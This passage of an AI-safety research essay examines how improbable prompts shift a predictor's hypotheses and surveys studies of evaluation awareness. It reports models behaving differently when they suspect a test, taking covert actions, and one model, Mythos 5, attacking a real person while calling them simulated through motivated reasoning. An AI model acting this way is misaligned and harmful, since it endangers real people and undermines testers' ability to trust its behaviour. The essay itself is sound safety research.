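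*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) proves that more search can fail to bring the failure rate to zero, even when prompts are drawn from a fixed distribution and not chosen by anyone. The result applies to prompts for which the very highest scores go mostly to unsafe answers. As the number of sampled answers, N, grows, we can expect many unsafe answers and almost no acceptable ones above some score, so the search selects an unsafe answer. If at least 2% of prompts are like this, the failure rate approaches 2% or more as N increases. A quantilizer with a fixed q avoids this because more search doesn't change q.

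Developers more often limit how far a trained system may move from a base policy, the behavior they started with. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the average penalty simulators receive for getting reality's probabilities wrong. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) explains that this limit is attractive because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy should remain very unlikely.

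How unlikely a disaster remains depends on the size of the divergence limit. For the same divergence, a quantilizer gives a much stronger guarantee than the limit alone. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 has a divergence of at most 6.6 bits and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. Another system with the same 6.6 bits could cause that disaster 38% of the time, because divergence is an average and nearly all of it can come from one outcome. To keep the probability below 1% for such a system, developers would have to set the limit at about 0.1 bits.

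Other proposals check each answer just before it is used, instead of relying on averages. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) looks for limits on the probability that an action causes harm in a particular context. Plausible hypotheses can disagree about the outcome, and nobody knows which is right, so the paper derives limits on the probability of harm that the true hypothesis would predict.

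For their Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the odds are one to a million with silence and one to a thousand with the answer. The answer then raises the log-odds of harm by about 10 bits, and the system withholds it if the increase exceeds a set threshold. The guardrail rightly depends on a comparison, so a long answer doesn't trigger it just by being long.

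The guardrail could catch some manipulated answers to ordinary questions, such as the weakened server code, but it uses the same kind of predictor. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantees relative to what an ideal reasoner would believe given the training data, not relative to the truth, and they require that nobody has selected those data adversarially. If the ideal reasoner assigns substantial probability to the planted hypothesis, the guardrail's estimate of harm will partly reflect what the simulators make that hypothesis predict.

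### Which tasks are ordinary enough

Keeping to ordinary inputs is hardly necessary for some predictors, because they can't represent a manipulator. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* describes a predictor that models only biased coins and starts with a smooth, single-peaked distribution over the bias (technically, a log-concave prior). No sequence of tosses can turn that distribution into a mixture of two different coins. By contrast, a long enough prompt can make a predictor based on the universal prior adopt any mixture of coins the user wants, although the construction is artificial and relies on the predictor treating the prompt as a program. A port's weather model is closer to the coin predictor, so its engineers can probably ask about imaginary storms without worrying about manipulation.

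For a broad predictor in which manipulated hypotheses have a small starting share, keeping to ordinary inputs seems a sufficient safeguard for routine work on real material, such as transcribing recordings, forecasting next week's electricity demand, finishing a half-written report or guessing what reviewers will say about a real draft. In these tasks the input already exists, nobody has selected it for being remarkable, and the user takes the first answer, so the chance of a manipulated answer stays close to the starting share.

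Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including Christiano's argument about simulators, and think all six are wrong. If they are right, users of an imitator have little reason to worry about the starting share. But a system is most clearly an imitator when it does what people in its situation would do, and a user who gives it the premise that people have finished alignment by next month is asking for something people almost never do.

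Hubinger and colleagues consider a stricter version of the safeguard, in which users accept that it is unsafe to ask a language model for anything beyond what a human would be likely to produce. They expect that developers would then need other methods to get stronger capabilities. Under this rule, a predictor could still be more useful than the people it imitates. Kosoy suggests that imitations could be superhuman in some ways because they run faster, make fewer random errors or start from good conditions, such as those of a person on a good day.

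Speed is the safest of these advantages, because getting a predicted page of notes in a second doesn't make the page less probable. Choosing a good day is a form of selection, and if only one day in a hundred is that good, the choice can increase the risk by up to a factor of 100, the same as a quantilizer with a q of 0.01.

An alignment researcher could therefore give the predictor her real notes and ask for tomorrow's page, which will probably contain a little progress, a mistake and some unrelated notes. Many researchers doing this every day might save a lot of time. To get a year's work at once, they would have to continue the forecast through hundreds of predicted days. A new AI could appear during those days, and small errors could make the notes unlike anything in the training data. If the researchers kept only the rare forecast that contained a solution, they would again be conditioning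 on an improbable result.

The safeguard is also too weak for decisions that a manipulator would gain a lot from influencing, unless users have good reason to believe that the starting share is small. Such decisions include what code to run on a company's servers and how to design its next AI, and both can come up in ordinary work through questions that contain nothing improbable.

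## What language models show so far

No published experiment appears to test directly whether an improbable query strengthens a planted hypothesis in a trained model. Such an experiment would be hard to design because researchers would have to recognise a continuation that came from simulators, and nobody knows what one would look like. There is evidence on the narrower questions of whether language models revise their forecasts as Bayes' rule requires and whether an implausible scenario makes them search for another explanation of their input.

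### The GPT-3.5 observations

The earliest evidence is the two informal observations from 2023 mentioned earlier. GPT-3.5 often rejected news articles dated after 2022, and one version credited its own essay to "an AI writer".

The model doesn't seem to have carefully compared explanations when it judged the articles. Hubinger and colleagues report that it accepted an article about Democrats doing well in midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated to July. If the model had been weighing how well each date fitted the text, it should have rejected these too, so its reaction to future dates may just have been a habit.

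Hubinger and colleagues published the first sample text they got from each prompt rather than picking the most striking ones, but one sample per prompt is very little evidence. They used a setting that should produce the same text every time. The "AI writer" essay came out the same when they repeated the test that day but not when they tried again later, so something about the model had changed. They dropped an earlier example, which put a future date in a prompt about alignment research, because further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

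The models' extra training as assistants is a further complication. Davinci, an earlier version without this training, was hard to test because it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text, but it did not seem to predict that a document called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" would contain a solution.

### Whether prompts work like evidence

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many explain it as a form of Bayesian reasoning.

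*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested how language models update their predictions on random sequences such as coin tosses. The models often started with biased expectations, but as they saw more tosses, their predictions changed about as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the starting probabilities rather than the updating. When the prompt stated that the coin was biased, the models tended to disregard the statement and rely on the example tosses.

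This supports the likelihood-ratio part of the argument, at least for coins. It also suggests that a premise stated in words can affect a real model much less than the same information shown as data. A user who writes "suppose that researchers have solved alignment" may be conditioning the model only weakly.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a similar weakness with premises that contradict what a model knows. It gave nine models 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and told them to use only what people knew before a certain date, when all the answers were still unknown. Some answers became known before the models' training data ended, so the models could have learned them, and the others became known only afterwards. If the models could follow the instruction, they should have done equally well on both groups of questions. They did not, so the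 instruction failed to put them in the position of forecasters who had never known the answers.

Theory gives some reason to expect Bayesian behavior from a well-trained model. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's prediction error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even an ideal predictor would have after reading the prompt, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The Bayes gap is the difference between the trained model and that ideal predictor. The paper proves upper limits on the error that depend on how many prompts the model saw in training and how long they were. But even when the average error is small, errors can be large on rare prompts, including improbable queries.

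*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) makes a related distinction in its title. A model could follow Bayes' rule on average and still depart from it in a particular case. For example, an ideal predictor that treats coin tosses as independent gives the same forecast whatever their order, but the paper cites earlier work on language models whose answers depend on the order of the examples in a prompt. The particular case matters more than the average to someone who asks a single important question.

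*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large models in practical settings. It uses one Bayesian model for both prompts and activation steering, in which researchers directly alter a model's internal signals.

### Whether models resemble the universal prior

A model could update correctly and still have a much narrower set of hypotheses than Solomonoff's prior, perhaps too narrow to include simulators. Researchers disagree about how closely language models resemble Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents them as approximations of it, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies this and describes a test.

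The test uses a small, computable version of the universal prior, with 177,591 short programs weighted by length. Many of them print the same symbols, so they amount to 3,945 different hypotheses. The paper compares this prior with KT, a simple method that predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol has appeared so far.

If a Bayesian mixture gives KT a starting weight of w, its total surprisal on any data can exceed KT's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. A weight of one in a thousand, for example, limits the gap to about 10 bits, because by then the mixture's forecasts would come from KT. The universal prior has a guarantee like this for every computable method. But the total surprisal of a neural network trained on samples from the programs exceeded KT's by 112.4 bits, and the gap was still growing by 5.1 bits with each new symbol. If that growth had continued, no fixed starting weight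 for KT could have explained it.

So this network did not behave like the universal prior. It might still have been doing good Bayesian inference over a narrower set of hypotheses, since a mixture that leaves out KT and everything like it has no such guarantee. A narrower set would weaken Christiano's argument about short programs that contain whole universes, at least for networks of this kind. It would matter less for the hidden-AI hypothesis, which a model can learn about from ordinary text.

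### When a strange scenario suggests a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers need to know about it because a model may behave better when it thinks somebody is checking. It is also the closest thing researchers have measured to the effect in this argument, since a strange scenario can make "this is a test" more probable than "this is really happening".

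Suppose that one in ten of a model's sessions is a test, and that an easy opportunity to sabotage safety research appears in half of the tests but in only one in a thousand real sessions. With these invented figures, a model that sees such an opportunity should raise its probability of being in a test from 10% to 98%.

The model would usually be right to conclude that it is being tested, because testers exist, run a great many tests and often invent dramatic situations. The same evidence would raise a planted hypothesis that started at one in a million to only about one in 2,000. Evaluation awareness can therefore show that models make this kind of inference, but not how much weight they give to simulators in other universes.

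Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to find out what makes models suspicious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as one with tool outputs that look fake.

First they took real coding tasks that their colleagues had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had a second model imitate the user and the computer. Shown a real session and an imitation, the best model picked out the imitation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. Then they kept the same kind of imitation but changed the task to safety research that the model could sabotage. The models told the test from real sessions much more often, and their explanations frequently mentioned the high stakes. The unusual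 task seems to have made the models suspicious even though the imitation was good.

Models also mentioned tests without being asked. When they could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Both did so less often when the research had an ordinary aim, such as improving a model's mathematics. These figures include passing remarks, and the models often then reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Souly and colleagues add that the same task from a real user would probably arouse the same suspicion, which is what we would expect if the models are responding to how improbable the task is.

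In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) varied the realism of the scenario itself. They ran 149 simulated tests in both an original version and one revised to look more like ordinary use. Each model then compared test sessions with real ones and said which looked more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test half the time.

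| Model | Original test chosen as more realistic | Revised test chosen as more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The models' outputs also showed less suspicion in the revised tests, as the argument predicts, although GPT-5.5's had shown so little to begin with that its change is less clear. But the revisions changed the content of the tests as well as their realism, making the misconduct they invited less blatant and more gradual. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the sessions still looked more realistic in the tests that kept their original purpose, so the change in content cannot explain all of the improvement.

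An experiment with better controls found smaller effects. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied twelve features of their scenarios independently and at random to estimate the effect of each. For three Claude 4.5 models, they measured how these features changed the odds that a model would mention a test. A conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans, or a threat to replace the model, changed the odds by at most a factor of 2 (1 bit). They had expected larger effects, since the scenarios often discussed these conflicts and threats at length. Less conspicuous features, such as whether a person would review the model's actions, had effects of about the same size.

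A factor of 2 is far smaller than the million-fold gains in the earlier examples. But the experiment measured how often models mentioned a test, and the probability a model assigns to being tested could change much more, or less, than that frequency.

An artificial environment doesn't always make models suspicious. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots, giving them camera images that were plainly not photographs. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. In dangerous tasks where researchers could read the reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of episodes when they gave a single reply and in 6% when they controlled the robot continuously. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

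Asking a model directly gives different results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had twelve models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the leading ones did much better than chance. The models sometimes disagreed about the same evidence. On the GDPVAL benchmark, GPT-5.4 more often gave weight to how realistic the work was, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of a test as decisive. Two predictors could likewise give the same query very different likelihood ratios.

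In the mixture described earlier, a hypothesis that gains weight also changes the answer. There is some evidence that suspecting a test changes a language model's behaviour in this way. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it took more covert actions, and when they introduced reasoning about being tested, it took fewer. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion doesn't always lead to safe behaviour. In one episode the model reasoned that the correct response to a simulated test might be to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid anyway, and poured it.

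### When real news looks invented

In most of these studies, the models that inferred they were being tested were right. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 mistakenly inferred that the real world was a test.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from November 2025, describes how Gemini 3 responded to a request to edit a text about recent AI news. The model's instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but Gemini 3 thought this date was in the future, doubted that GPT-5 existed, and treated the text as fiction set in an "imagined future".

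*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives political examples. In one, a user asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. The model found real search results but judged them "almost certainly simulated", because they described a world in which Trump had won the election, Vance was vice president and Kirk had been assassinated. It reasoned that it was probably being tested on its ability to treat invented events as real.

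This case is closer to the argument than one in which a model correctly guesses that it is being tested. The model received real search results that it found very improbable, and it concluded that somebody had made them up. Suppose it gave the results a probability of 2^−20 if they were real and 2^−12 if somebody had written them for a test. The second explanation would gain 8 bits over the first, enough to raise its probability from 1% to about 72%.

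A model with an accurate picture of 2025 would have assigned the news a higher probability. Gemini's mistake shows how real, unselected inputs can strengthen a false explanation when none of a predictor's hypotheses describes the world well enough. The consequences were mild because the explanation that gained probability involved an imaginary tester with no wish to harm the user.

GPT-3.5 had also doubted articles with future dates. Hubinger and colleagues had invented those dates, so the model was right to reject the articles, whatever its reasons, whereas Gemini rejected a real date and real news.

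### Assistants are not pure predictors

The models in these recent studies are assistants. Developers trained them first to predict text, and then to follow instructions, complete tasks and give answers that people rate highly. As a result, their output is no longer simply a forecast of what text would come next.

This makes it harder to interpret a remark such as "this is a test". The model may have weighed the evidence. It may also have learned to make such remarks in training, where every session really was an exercise, or from the many online articles about AI testing. A pure predictor could also give weight to a planted hypothesis without ever mentioning simulators, because the hypothesis would affect only its forecasts, so counting suspicious remarks would not detect it.

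An assistant can also favor an explanation because it is convenient. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real person during a cybersecurity test. The person maintained a piece of public software and had nothing to do with the test, but the model described them as simulated.

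Mythos 5's reasons were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software's files included one with instructions for an AI coding assistant. The investigators point out that a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the file should not have made an AI maintainer seem more likely.

The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model, including less capable Anthropic models. All of these justifications favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The investigators call this motivated reasoning and think it probably comes from training that rewards finished tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is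 indirect, since they don't know the details of the training.

Mythos 5's answers also did not match its actions. In simulated repeats of the incident, the investigators added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. After about four additions, when asked, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it simply continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. If its probability that the maintainer was simulated had determined both its answers and its actions, they should have changed together.

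Eight models also went through 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios, in which another model made up the result of every action. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, stated that the results were fabricated in 89% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs while it was working, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

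Astra's answers show that a model can treat it as a serious possibility that somebody is making up its data, but not whether the predictor it was trained from had a fixed assumption about its data source or would have accepted a simulated copy. To find out, researchers would need to study that predictor's forecasts, rather than its remarks, before its assistant training.
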